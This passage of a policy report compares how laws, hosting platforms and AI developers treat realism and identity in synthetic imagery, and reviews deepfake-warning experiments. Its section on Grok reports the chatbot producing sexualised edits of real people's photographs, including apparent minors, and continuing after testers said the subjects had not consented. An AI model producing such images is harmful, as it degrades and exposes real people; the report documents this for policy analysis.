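| Directive 2011/93/EU, images of invented children | Yes | No | Only if realistic |

### Which reasons support a realism condition?

The abuse of real children justifies the strictest laws, but it supports testing whether a picture involves a real child more directly than testing whether it looks realistic. Realism is useful evidence because a photograph-like picture is more likely than a drawing to record actual abuse. Once investigators know that a picture derives from abuse, its style should not matter. The English rule on tracings follows this reasoning.

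AI makes this reason harder to apply, because a model may have learned from images of a real child who does not appear in its output. Mai and colleagues write that models trained on abuse images revictimise survivors. That is a strong argument against a model trained on images of one child's abuse. It is weaker for a general model whose developers failed to remove a few hundred illegal pictures from an enormous dataset, because those pictures may not have affected any given output. In either case, the harm does not depend on whether the output looks like a photograph.

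The difficulty of proving that a real child was involved is the reason that best supports a realism condition. The Justice Department's brief in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* quotes a 1996 congressional finding that computers could make it "virtually impossible" to tell whether real children had been involved. Investigators face that problem only with images that might be real, so a ban based on it need not cover cartoons.

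The Supreme Court's 2002 answer rested on principle, but it was easier to accept when invented images were seldom convincing. Investigators can now spend time searching for a child who does not exist when they could be helping a real one. The two concurring judges in *Anderegg* cited testimony from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children about this burden. One narrower response is to make the defendant prove that the image is synthetic, as section 2252A often does. However, a defendant who downloaded the image probably lacks the prompt and settings that the person who generated it may still have.

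Normalisation is the claim that sexual images of children make abuse seem acceptable or encourage it. The European Union gives this reason in recital 11 of its 2026 amendments, where it refers to CSAM that is "wholly or partially synthetic". If the claim is true, drawings could have the same effect, and a realism condition would be justified only if realistic images had a stronger effect. The findings that the Seventh Circuit quoted do not distinguish between drawings and realistic images. The grooming argument also applies to drawings, since an offender could show a child a cartoon as well as a photograph, though a child might more readily believe that a realistic picture shows what other children do.

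Offence supports a rule based on subject matter, because people may object to a sexual drawing of a child even when they know that nobody was harmed or deceived. Outside obscenity, American courts do not accept offence as a reason to ban speech, which is why section 1466A relies heavily on the Miller test. Canadian and English law give offence more weight. A law based on offence is not limited to pictures that harm or deceive someone, so its protection for serious art depends on exceptions for artistic value and on how prosecutors and juries apply them.

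## How do hosting platforms use realism and identity in their rules?

The largest video platforms use realism mainly to decide which AI-generated posts need a label. When they remove a post, it is usually because of its subject, such as nudity, or because it harms a real person. Sites that distribute image models or adult material rely more on identity, partly because payment companies push them to.

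### YouTube's disclosure rule

YouTube requires creators to disclose photorealistic material that they generate or meaningfully alter with AI. Its help page, *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, applies this to content that makes a real person appear to say or do something they didn't, alters footage of a real event or place, or shows a realistic scene that never occurred. Only the first category depends on who appears. YouTube's examples include a public figure stealing something and hospital workers turning away the sick, and the second need not show anyone recognisable. In a video, both photo-like test images would therefore have to be disclosed, but neither cartoon would.

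The exemptions cover clearly unreal scenes, such as someone riding a unicorn, and minor edits such as beauty filters. Creators may also clone their own voices without disclosing it, even if the clone sounds entirely real. They must, however, disclose AI-generated music whenever it is the main focus of a video.

YouTube used to base the prominence of its AI labels on a video's subject. Under *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content*, most labels appeared only in the expanded description, but videos about health, news, elections or finance also carried one on the video itself. *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* replaced this rule in May 2026. Photorealistic content now gets the prominent label whatever its topic, while unrealistic or animated content gets a note in the description. The new rule is simpler, but it gives a fake surfing clip the same label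 as a fake election video.

YouTube also began labelling content automatically when its systems detect significant photorealistic AI use. Creators can usually reverse a mistaken label, but not if the video came from YouTube's own AI tools or carries C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of how a file was made. A label does not reduce a video's audience or earnings. Creators who repeatedly fail to disclose risk having videos removed or losing their share of advertising revenue.

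YouTube uses both realism and identifiability in its privacy process. Since 2024, people have been able to ask it to remove realistic AI imitations of their face or voice, and its likeness-detection tool helps some of them find such videos. YouTube also considers whether the video is parody and whether the person is a public figure, so a video that meets both tests may stay up.

### TikTok and Instagram

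TikTok requires a label when AI creates or significantly edits realistic-looking people or scenes. The rule also covers some edits made without AI, including edits that show someone doing something they didn't do or make a person unrecognisable (Rodrigue, 2026, *TikTok AI disclosure policy*). Face swaps and cloned voices need labels, but makeup filters and generic text-to-speech voices don't.

TikTok told Fortune (2024) that creators do not have to label cartoon-style AI content unless it breaks another policy, such as the one on impersonation. But the company's definition of AI-generated content, quoted in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, includes paintings, cartoons and anime, so a cartoon can carry TikTok's AI label even though its creator did not have to add one. Partnership on AI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content* describes deciding where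 mandatory disclosure should begin as one of the company's difficulties.

If a creator omits the label, TikTok may add one, limit the post's reach or remove the post. A label does not protect every post, since TikTok also prohibits AI-generated material that is seriously misleading on public matters or harmful to real people, according to Rodrigue. MediaPost's *TikTok Takes Clearer Stance Against AI Misinformation* reports that the ban on harmful misinformation applies whatever the poster intended. *TikTok投入逾400萬美元 擴大AI素養教育並測試新一代垃圾內容偵測系統* (黃, 2026) reports that the current guidelines took effect on 24 September 2026 and that TikTok has labelled more than three billion videos as AI-generated.

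Instagram's labelling requirement for users is narrower, covering photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio but not still images, according to *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026). Someone who posts the photo-like bribe picture as a photograph does not have to label it, although Instagram may label it automatically.

### An audit of labels under EU law

Rijsbosch and colleagues also measured which posts carry labels. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, lists marking deepfakes prominently among the measures that very large platforms can take against systemic risks. Platform labels matter because the AI Act's labelling duty exempts people who post in a purely personal capacity.

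At the end of August 2026 the researchers collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They searched for 15 words connected with public risks, such as "war", "police" and "migrants", and five connected with AI. They then examined a random sample of 500 posts, 125 from each platform.

The coders first looked for clear signs that software had generated or manipulated the picture, whether or not the software was AI. They then applied the European Commission's four criteria for a deepfake from the viewpoint of someone with little digital experience who watches once at normal speed. They ignored any visible AI label at this stage because they wanted to measure labels.

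Rijsbosch and colleagues did not count cartoons or "highly stylised" depictions of politicians as deepfakes, because both failed the criterion of resemblance. They found similarity to a particular subject hard to judge across such varied posts, so they asked instead whether the content imitated a genuine recording. This makes the coding more consistent, but it means that a caricature everyone recognises fails a test of resemblance. They acknowledge that they saw plenty of potentially harmful content that their criteria excluded, including stylised politicians.

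Under the codebook, photorealistic war footage from a video game can count as a deepfake unless the clip clearly looks like gaming footage, but YouTube's disclosure exemption for gameplay has no such condition.

The coders classed 177 of the 500 posts as generated or manipulated and 75 as deepfakes. Of the 43 deepfakes found through the risk-related words, only 14, or 33%, carried a platform label. Because this sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 47%, and the figures for individual platforms are even less certain. The coders probably missed some of the most convincing fakes, because they required clear signs of manipulation. Labels were more common on posts found through the AI-related words, perhaps because people who mention AI in a caption are more willing to disclose it.

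The deepfakes with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views. Four on X were age-restricted, and all four were sexual. Before discussing their differences, pairs of coders agreed on whether a post was a deepfake about 84% of the time. Moderators, who have less time per post, would probably agree less often.

In a second experiment, the researchers asked ten AI tools for hyperrealistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. The prompt named nobody, so the experiment tested how platforms treat realism without identity. The platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads. Instagram labelled the highest share (14 of 17) and X the lowest (7 of 17).

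Fifteen of the 17 files carried machine-readable signs of their AI origin, so in many of the cases where a label was missing, the platform had failed to read or act on those signs. TikTok (2025) says it also uses its own detection models, but it missed both files from OpenAI even though they carried C2PA data. An automatic system that relies on such data tests where a file came from, not how real it looks, so it can label a cartoon that carries the data and miss a convincing fake whose maker has removed it.

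### Meta's rules on nudity and real people

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, restricts nudity by subject matter. Under its published policy, it removes sexual imagery by default to prevent people from sharing non-consensual or underage material. The restrictions on sexual activity also cover digitally created content, with exceptions for education, humour and satire. Meta allows photographs of nude paintings and sculptures, but it has no general exemption for explicit images of invented adults. Its policy on sexual content involving children covers non-real depictions with a human likeness, including art and fictional characters, which makes it closer to Canadian law than to the US definition of CSAM.

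Sexualised images of real adults fall under separate rules, which the Oversight Board examined in a July 2024 case. Meta created the Board as an independent body to review its moderation decisions. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its policy recommendations do not. The case concerned two explicit AI-generated images, one resembling an Indian public figure and the other an American one.

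Facebook removed the American image automatically because it matched a bank of known violations. A user reported the Indian image on Instagram, but the system closed both the report and the appeal without human review. Meta removed the image only after the Board took up the case. Meta had relied on news coverage when it added the American image to the bank, and the Board worried that this approach would fail victims who aren't famous.

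The Board held that both images broke a bullying rule against "derogatory sexualized photoshop or drawings". The word "drawings" makes this rule wider than the TAKE IT DOWN Act or the English offence, because a sexualised cartoon of a real person can break it. The Board wanted Meta to make the wording clearer by replacing "derogatory" with "non-consensual" and "photoshop" with a broader term, and to move the rule to its policy on sexual exploitation.

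Meta's existing rule on intimate images also looked for signs that someone had made the picture privately or non-commercially. That test makes little sense for a fabricated scene, and Congress faced the same problem when it wrote separate conditions for forgeries. The Board responded by treating AI generation itself as a sign that the person had not consented. This presumption is sensible for most victims but wrong for an adult performer who generates images of herself.

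In February 2024 Meta's Oversight Board reviewed an edited video that falsely suggested Joe Biden had touched his adult granddaughter inappropriately. Meta had left the video up because its rule covered only AI-made videos of people saying things they hadn't said. The Board agreed that the rule did not cover the video but called the rule incoherent. It recommended that Meta cover actions as well as speech, whatever the editing method, and use labels more often than removal. Meta then widened its labelling and stopped removing videos solely because someone had manipulated them.

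In June 2025 the Oversight Board considered a gambling promotion that used a manipulated video of the footballer Ronaldo Nazário. It found that Meta let only specialist teams, not ordinary reviewers, enforce its ban on fake celebrity endorsements. Unlike a nudity rule, an identity rule of this kind requires someone to know who the celebrity is and work out whether the endorsement is real.

### Models made to depict particular people

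A site that hosts image models has to decide whether its rules apply only to the pictures it displays or also to the pictures a model could produce. Until May 2025, Civitai, the main site for sharing add-on models, mostly applied its rules to the pictures it displayed. It banned sexual or suggestive depictions of real people but did not clearly ban models made to depict them. Hawkins and colleagues point out that an uploader could therefore comply by advertising such a model with harmless sample images.

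The researchers' count of almost 35,000 comes largely from Civitai. They found 34,439 models there that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", and an initial check suggested that nearly all were meant to produce photorealistic images of identifiable people. The count misses models that uploaders tagged differently. The researchers generated no images, and the download figures don't show how many pictures people made or how many were sexual. About 14.5% of the models were tagged "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but Civitai's rules gave uploaders a reason to avoid explicit tags.

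A closer study of two model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, identified about 2,080 models of real people, 96% of which depicted women. Of the 2,804 uploaders, one had posted 975 of the "Celebrity" models and about half had posted just one. Banning the most active accounts could have removed many models, though other users could have uploaded copies.

Hugging Face, a larger site that hosts many kinds of AI models, already prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people represented. Hawkins and colleagues still found almost 200 models of real people there, and no mention of consent in the descriptions they examined. By contrast, Civitai banned photorealistic depictions of minors, and they found no models there designed to produce them. Enforcement therefore seems to have mattered as much as the wording of the rules.

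In May 2025 Civitai banned all models and images that depict real people, including non-sexual ones. The ban applies even if the output is unrealistic or the person consented. It closed the gap that Hawkins and colleagues had described, but only on Civitai. In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

### Payment companies and adult sites

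Civitai banned depictions of real people under both legal and commercial pressure. It cited new laws, including the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but its card processor was also about to stop serving it because the site allowed AI-generated explicit content. The ban did not resolve the processor's objection, which was to explicit content in general, and Civitai lost card payments that month.

Payment companies have long imposed identity checks on adult sites. Since 2021, Mastercard has required banks that serve these sites to make sure the sites verify the age and identity of the people depicted and keep proof of their consent. An invented person has no identity document and cannot consent. If a photorealistic image arrives without these records, the site can't easily tell whether it shows an invented person or a real one who never consented.

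OnlyFans, a subscription site best known for adult content, allows AI-generated content only if it depicts the verified creator and carries a label. Most deepfake laws restrict images because they show an identifiable person, but OnlyFans requires AI-generated content to show one. Its rule excludes both images of celebrities who haven't consented and photorealistic images of invented adults.

Payment rules can still restrict drawn or animated material. In July 2025, after campaigners complained to payment companies about sexual games, the game store Steam barred content that might break its payment processors' standards and removed some games. Another store, itch.io, temporarily hid its adult games from search. Many of these games contained only animated characters. Mastercard denied requiring restrictions on lawful games, so it is unclear how much of the pressure came from the card networks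 and how much from intermediaries.

### Where platforms go further than the law

The First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies. TikTok can therefore remove a misleading political deepfake even though a federal court stopped California from enforcing its ban on such content. The last column of the table gives examples of content that is generally lawful in the United States but may still be removed by a platform.

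| Platform and rule | Main test | Consequence | Lawful content it may remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, disclosure | Realism | Label; possible removal after repeated failures | Unlabelled fake footage of a storm |
| YouTube, privacy requests | Realism and identity | Possible removal | Realistic, non-sexual imitation of a private person |
| TikTok, labelling | Realism | Label, reduced reach or removal | Unlabelled realistic scene with invented people |
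| TikTok, harmful AI content | Deception or harm to a real person | Removal | Misleading political deepfake |
| Instagram, labelling | Realism, for video and audio | Label | None under this rule alone |
| Meta, adult nudity | Subject matter | Removal, with exceptions | Consensual adult nudity |
| Meta, sexualised images of real people | Identity | Removal | Sexualised drawing of a real adult |
| Civitai, models and images | Identity | Removal | Model that makes ordinary portraits of a celebrity |
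| OnlyFans, AI content | Identity: must depict the verified creator | Removal | Explicit image of an invented adult |

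## How do makers of image, video and text models use these tests?

Developers mainly use identifiability to decide whose face or voice a model may reproduce, and realism to decide how cautious to be with the result. Most also ban explicit sexual content regardless of who it shows, so the two tests matter less for that content. The main exception is xAI, whose chatbot, Grok, allowed some nudity if the adult was imaginary. That restriction failed in late December 2025, when users began editing photographs of real people in large numbers. Rules for text models also use the identity test but have no direct counterpart to photorealism.

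### Real people in Sora

OpenAI changed its rules on real people several times during the short life of its video generator, Sora. The *Sora System Card* (2024) describes the first version, which let only some users upload pictures or videos of people. Software rewrote prompts to remove the names of public figures, and a filter flagged attempts to show people in harmful or misleading ways.

The first version of Sora applied a realism test to images of children. It rejected uploaded images of realistic children but allowed animated or sketched ones in non-sexual scenes, although its age classifier often confused the two. Under this rule, OpenAI did not have to work out whether a particular child existed.

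OpenAI filtered election videos by subject matter, screening for "fraudulent, unethical or otherwise illegal activity", which would include a video of a candidate taking a bribe. OpenAI also checked for visual styles that could make such a video misleading. On about 500 synthetic prompts, the filter caught 98% of those it should have, and about 11% of the prompts it flagged were harmless.

The second version, released in September 2025, was stricter about identity. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), it did not generate public figures from text, and it blocked other real people unless they had opted in through a feature called cameos, later renamed characters. People who opted in decided who could use their likeness, could see every video that included it, even unpublished drafts, and could withdraw access at any time. Consent therefore allowed realistic fake videos of identifiable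 people, which the rule otherwise blocked.

OpenAI tested its sexual-content filters separately for prompts with and without a likeness. The filters blocked 98.4% of the unsafe videos that used a likeness and 96.0% of those that didn't. They also mistakenly blocked slightly fewer harmless videos when a likeness was used. The two sets of prompts were different, so the gap may reflect differences in their difficulty.

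OpenAI required living people to opt in before users could depict them, but it allowed depictions of dead public figures until someone objected. Users soon recreated Fred Rogers, Tupac Shakur and Robin Williams, as MPR News (2025) reported. After complaints from the family of Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI tightened its safeguards for historical figures and let estates ask for a likeness to be excluded. It maintained that there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting such people, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025).

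OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) announced a looser rule for uploads in March. Users could animate photographs of family and friends after attesting that everyone shown had consented. These videos had tighter limits than those made with the characters feature, which is sensible because a user's word is weaker evidence of consent than the person's own participation. OpenAI also kept its policies for Sora stricter than those for still images, citing video's greater realism and the addition of motion and sound. Sora closed on 26 April, so there was little time to see how well the new upload rule worked.

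### OpenAI's images and its general policy

For still images, OpenAI let public figures opt out of being depicted instead of requiring their consent first. *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) noted that OpenAI's image model could often depict a public figure from a text prompt, and offered a form for those who objected. The rule on editing was stricter and required users to have the explicit consent of any real person whose image they edited, whether the result was a photograph or a cartoon.

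OpenAI's current general rules, *Usage policies* (2026), took effect on 20 November and cover all of its products. They prohibit using someone's likeness, "including their photorealistic image or voice", without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". The word "including" means that a likeness need not be photorealistic, but the condition about authenticity still leaves most drawings outside the ban.

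This clause covers only one of the four test images, the photo-like picture of the real politician. The photo-like picture of the invented politician could still break the separate bans on deceit and election interference if somebody used it to mislead voters. The cartoon of the real politician could also break the bans on defamation or political campaigning, depending on its use. The ban on "non-consensual intimate content" includes neither test, so a sexual drawing of a real person may violate OpenAI's policy even though the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not cover it.

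A model cannot detect most of these conditions. Whether an image confuses anyone depends on where the user posts it, and people give consent outside the conversation. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in the first Sora system card, using the example of a protest scene that is legitimate in a film but disinformation if someone presents it as news. The company added that preventing every such misuse would be neither practical nor advisable.

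OpenAI's published tests provide little evidence of how well the likeness rule works. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that filters caught 96.1% of the violating images the model produced in its standard mode, but only 87.5% in its slower "thinking" mode. The model produced far fewer violating images in thinking mode, however, and in both modes fewer than 1% of attempts got a violating image past the filters.

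OpenAI reports an overall failure rate of 1.09% for the main version of the newer Images 2.5. The rate was 0.52% for sexual content and 1.64% for the residual category that includes fabricated depictions of real people. Because that category also covers other material, outsiders can't tell how often a compromising picture of a real person got through. All the prompts were deliberately difficult, so ordinary users would see violating images less often.

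### Google, Midjourney and open-weight models

In August 2024, after a six-month pause, Google again let its Gemini chatbot generate images of people, but not photorealistic images of identifiable individuals. Like most deepfake laws, this rule applied only to images that met both the realism and identifiability tests. Google also excluded images of children and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes, whatever their style.

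Google gave software developers a separate setting for its Imagen models, with options to block people altogether, allow only adults, or allow adults and children. None of these options allowed celebrities. The setting tests whether a person appears and how old they look, not realism or identity, which suits a shop or a children's app that doesn't need faces.

Newer Google models can take a likeness from reference photographs. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* that Nano Banana Pro accepts up to 14 reference images and can keep five characters consistent across pictures. Blocking a list of celebrity names offers little protection when a user uploads photographs of a neighbour. Users can also place one person in a series of fabricated scenes that seem to corroborate each other.

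Realistic images can also cause trouble when they show no people. Google withdrew an image-generation tool from Google Earth in 2026 after misleading reconstructions from the map circulated. Wu and colleagues describe fabricated corporate notices and warn that models can now render text well enough to forge invoices and receipts. A forged receipt shows no person and no sensitive subject, so a realism test covers it more easily than an identity test or a ban on nudity.

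Midjourney, an image generator, has relied more on subject matter. Its community guidelines have prohibited nudity and gore in any style. They have also prohibited offensive or inflammatory images of public figures. That rule depends on identity but not realism, so it could cover a harsh political cartoon. In the months before the 2024 US election, Midjourney went further and blocked prompts for pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

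Alibaba runs Qwen-Image 3.0 Pro on its own servers, but its open-weight Qwen-Image 2.1 runs on users' own machines. Wu and colleagues point out that licences and the law have to replace filters there.

### Who allows adult content

OpenAI's rule on adult content covers fictional people as well as real ones. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, bars erotica and extreme gore except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or similar contexts (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI was also exploring a "grown-up mode" while drawing "a hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. Under such a mode, the main test would have become whether content depicted an identifiable real person.

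Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced an adult mode for ChatGPT that month. He said it would offer erotica to verified adults without turning the chatbot into a pornography generator, according to TechSpot. OpenAI delayed the mode twice, then shelved it in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The company wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before launching it, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). That concern is about the user, so it would apply even if every character were invented. In September 2026 the mode still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

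| Developer | Adult content | Additional rule for real people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Explicit content barred outside limited contexts; adult mode on hold | No non-consensual intimate content; no confusing use of a likeness without consent |
| Google, policy of December 2024 | Pornographic content barred, with exceptions such as art and education | No non-consensual intimate imagery |
| Midjourney | Nudity barred | No offensive images of public figures |
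| Stability AI (open-weight), policy of July 2025 | Sexually explicit content barred | No non-consensual intimate imagery |
| xAI, statements of January 2026 | Some nudity of imaginary adults allowed | No sexualised images of real people |

### Grok and the imaginary adult

In mid-January 2026, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote on X that Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, but not real ones, when adult content was switched on. He compared the standard to that of R-rated films and said it would vary with each country's laws. xAI's acceptable-use policy also banned depicting people's likenesses "in a pornographic manner".

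In principle this rule has a good justification, since an imaginary adult has no privacy to lose, and it avoids treating all nudity as harmful. But applying it requires determining whether the person is real, and systems can fail to apply it even to very famous people. In August 2025 a reporter for The Verge tried Grok's "spicy" video setting and received partly nude footage of Taylor Swift without having asked for nudity.

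The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes in detail how the problem grew. PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for businesses, and X Corp. is xAI's sister company, which runs the social network X. In spring 2025, xAI let users ask the @Grok account on X to generate and edit images. That July, it introduced Grok Imagine, a model that was better at preserving a person's face during editing. On 23 and 24 December, it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures other people had posted.

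Each of these changes made the identity rule more important and harder to enforce. When someone edits a holiday photograph of a real woman, a better model keeps her more recognisable. She may be someone whom neither the software nor anyone at xAI can identify, so a list of celebrities does not protect her.

A photograph of a person on a social network almost always shows somebody real, however, so xAI could have refused to sexualise anyone in an uploaded photo-like picture, even if its system couldn't identify them. OpenAI's launch restriction for Sora 2 used realism as a substitute for identity in this way. Such a rule also prevents users from making sexual edits to photo-like characters they have invented, but that loss seems small beside the risk to real people.

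The wording of xAI's policy left another gap because it set the threshold by how explicit the resulting image was. A picture of someone in a bikini is not pornographic in the ordinary sense, but it can still humiliate a person who posted a photograph of herself fully dressed. The people depicted also objected to having their photographs altered.

Publication made the harm worse. Images from xAI's separate app stayed private unless the user shared them, but @Grok posted its results in the public thread, often beneath the original photograph, so making an image also distributed it. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that the concerns arose mainly from @Grok, and criticised xAI for not assessing @Grok's privacy risks separately.

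xAI had considered part of the danger in advance. Its assessment of Grok mentioned photorealistic images made for sexual exploitation or blackmail, but the extra precaution it listed was a limit on requests from people who had not logged in. It did not consider that large numbers of ordinary account holders might make such images, and it rated the occasional sexualised deepfake as a "low" risk.

### How many images there were

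The published estimates measure different things, and none of them counts identifiable people who had not consented.

| Who counted | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher | Images that @Grok posted over 24 hours in early January | More than 6,000 sexualised images an hour |
| The New York Times | Review of images among about 4.4 million that @Grok posted over nine days | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women |
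| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Extrapolation from a sample of 20,000 images, 29 December to 8 January | About 3 million sexualised images, more than 23,000 of them showing children |
| AI Forensics | Analysis of more than 20,000 images, 25 December to 1 January | More than half showed people in minimal clothing; 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger |
| X Corp. | Removals following reports from users in Canada, up to 6 March | 126 posts identified as CSAM or NCII |

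The first two results are fairly consistent, since 6,000 images an hour would add up to about 1.3 million in nine days, a little below the newspaper's figure. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate is higher partly because it included men and children and covered two more days. Its definition also included swimwear, and the Center did not check whether the original photograph was already revealing or whether the person had agreed. Some users were probably editing pictures of themselves.

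X Corp.'s figure is much smaller than the others, but it covers one country, depends on somebody noticing and reporting a post, and uses categories that exclude many bikini pictures. xAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it had no reliable way to produce a breakdown for its separate app. The commissioner took no position on the total and concluded only that such images were present, which the companies did not deny.

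### What xAI changed and what regulators found

X Corp. and xAI say they began investigating on 28 December. On 8 January xAI made its first major technical changes, blocking @Grok from producing sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people and limiting its image generation to paying subscribers. The subscriber limit reduced the number of users but did not change what subscribers could ask for. On 14 January xAI extended the block to its other Grok services. Around the same time, X announced that @Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing, which the word "pornographic" had not covered.

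AI Forensics found that the share of sampled images showing minimal clothing fell to nearly 10% by mid-January. X Corp. later reported that "unwanted sexual content violations" had fallen by about half, but the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada objected that the company had not given the starting total. The public account seems to have improved more than the private tools. In January, Reuters reporters tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues and told it that the people shown had not consented. It still produced sexualised images for most of their prompts.

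By June, xAI had improved its detection of requests to remove or alter clothing, and of images of minors. A filter on clothing requests checks the requested change, so it can work without identifying the person.

Governments reacted quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January, and Britain's communications regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations. The EU's ban on nudification systems and xAI's challenge to Minnesota's law came later.

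The Canadian report, published on 11 June 2026, found that xAI and X Corp. had broken the law in two ways. They had not obtained valid consent to use people's personal information for sexualised deepfakes, and a reasonable person would not consider that use appropriate. The companies replied that users bear primary responsibility for what they generate and that the purposes were "personal" and "artistic". The commissioner answered that the companies had built the tool, hosted it and made it available as part of a business.

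Canadian privacy law relies mainly on identifiability. It defines personal information as information "about an identifiable individual", and the commissioner held that a generated image qualifies even if what it shows is false. A sexual cartoon of a recognisable person might therefore count too, although the commissioner's report did not decide this.

The commissioner recommended suspending Grok Imagine until the companies could show that their safeguards worked. The companies refused, but agreed to annual outside audits and quarterly reports with supporting data. The commissioner declared the complaint well-founded and unresolved. According to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026), he cannot fine the companies or compel them to comply.

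### Real people in generated text

OpenAI's rule on erotica applies to text, audio and images. In one Model Spec example, a user requests an explicit story about two strangers on a train, and the acceptable response is a non-explicit version. The explicit version is ruled out even though both characters are invented, so neither identity nor realism affects the result. Rules for a model that allowed erotica would have to distinguish real people from invented characters, as the rules for Grok's image tools did.

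The laws on sexual deepfakes cover images and, in the EU, audio, so they offer little guidance for text. Sexual writing about a real person falls mainly under the law on harassment, privacy and defamation. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit harassment and defamation in any medium, and their ban on non-consensual intimate content isn't limited to pictures.

For defamation, the nearest equivalent of realism is whether a reader would take the text as fact. A short story in which a real politician accepts a bribe is obviously fiction, but the same scene written as a news report could damage her reputation. A text model may also have to judge whether the accusation is accurate, because the report could be true, whereas a generated photograph of the bribe is a fabrication even if the bribe took place.

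Presentation mattered in an American libel case. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT generated a false claim, in reply to a journalist, that he faced a lawsuit accusing him of embezzlement. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT's warnings about mistakes meant that a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact. Those warnings are lost when somebody copies the text into an email, much as the parody label was lost when Elon Musk reposted the Harris video.

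A user can easily name someone in text, but it is hard to verify whether that person is real. The full name of a famous actor leaves little doubt, but "Anna from accounts" could be the user's colleague or a fictional character. Without a photograph to suggest that she exists, the model has to rely on what the user reveals about her. Refusing every request that contains an ordinary name would rule out most fiction, so some requests about private people will get through.

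Some text rules protect the recipient. The Model Spec allows a persuasive political speech for a general audience but not a letter that exploits "my neighbor John's insecurities" to change his vote. John doesn't have to be identifiable to the model for this rule to apply, because the user has said that he is a specific person and the intended target.

The Model Spec also lets the model translate, summarise or correct sensitive text that the user supplies. OpenAI reasons that this adds little risk, since the user already has the material and the model is not allowed to add new disallowed content. OpenAI also tells the model to assume the user has the right to provide the text. The same assumption would be dangerous in a photo editor, because a user may supply an innocent picture and have the editor add the sexual content.

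## Does harm to people depend on realism and identifiability?

Some harms depend on realism, some on identifiability, and a few on neither. A fake deceives viewers about an event only if it looks real enough to serve as evidence, but it does not have to show anyone recognisable. A fake can degrade the person it depicts even when every viewer knows it is fake, as long as someone connects it with that person. Images that show only invented people can still harm third parties.

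Most of the evidence comes from attitude surveys and online experiments with made-up scenarios. These measure how people judge deepfakes or what they infer from them, which may differ from what victims suffer.

### Deceived viewers

Many deceptive images contain no recognisable person. Wu and colleagues list a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon and synthetic scenes of aircraft landing at a burning airport in Beirut. A rule limited to identifiable people would cover neither.

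A fake may also harm someone who does not appear in it. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran two experiments with 1,250 British participants each. Everyone read about a fictional hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake of a supposed witness who named a local politician as the driver, while a control group saw no video. People who watched the deepfake thought the politician more likely to be guilty than the control group did, even though he never appeared in it.

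This video is closest to the photo-like test image of an invented person. It harms a particular politician only because the witness speaks his name. A face-matching system would not identify anyone to protect, but a check of the script might.

### Do warnings remove the effect?

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether a label lets viewers disregard a fake, as legislators often assume. They ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. The first two used a video of an invented official, John Carter, who seemed to admit taking a bribe. The third used an invented vegan influencer who confessed to eating meat.

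Some participants first read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read a specific warning that this video was one. The researchers then asked whether the person was guilty and why. The table shows the share of participants in the second and third experiments who said the person was guilty because of what they had seen in the video.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
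|---|---|---|---|
| Fake, official | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Genuine, official | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Fake, influencer | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| Genuine, influencer | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

In a control version of the official's video, background noise hid the confession, and only 10.4% judged him guilty based on what they saw. The specific warning therefore removed about half of the fake's effect. Some of the remaining effect came from people who didn't believe the warning, but between 45% and 54% of participants who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it to conclude that the person was guilty.

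These figures probably overstate how irrational the viewers were. John Carter exists only in the experiment, and participants knew nothing else about him. Some may have treated the confession as part of the story, much as a cinema audience accepts that a character is a thief. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. A voter who sees a flagged video of a real politician usually has other information about that politician.

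Spearing and colleagues found a similar partial effect in their larger samples. In their second experiment, some participants saw a deepfake warning and were told in an introduction that the witness had fraud convictions. Together, these reduced the video's influence by only about half, compared with an unflagged video of a respected doctor.

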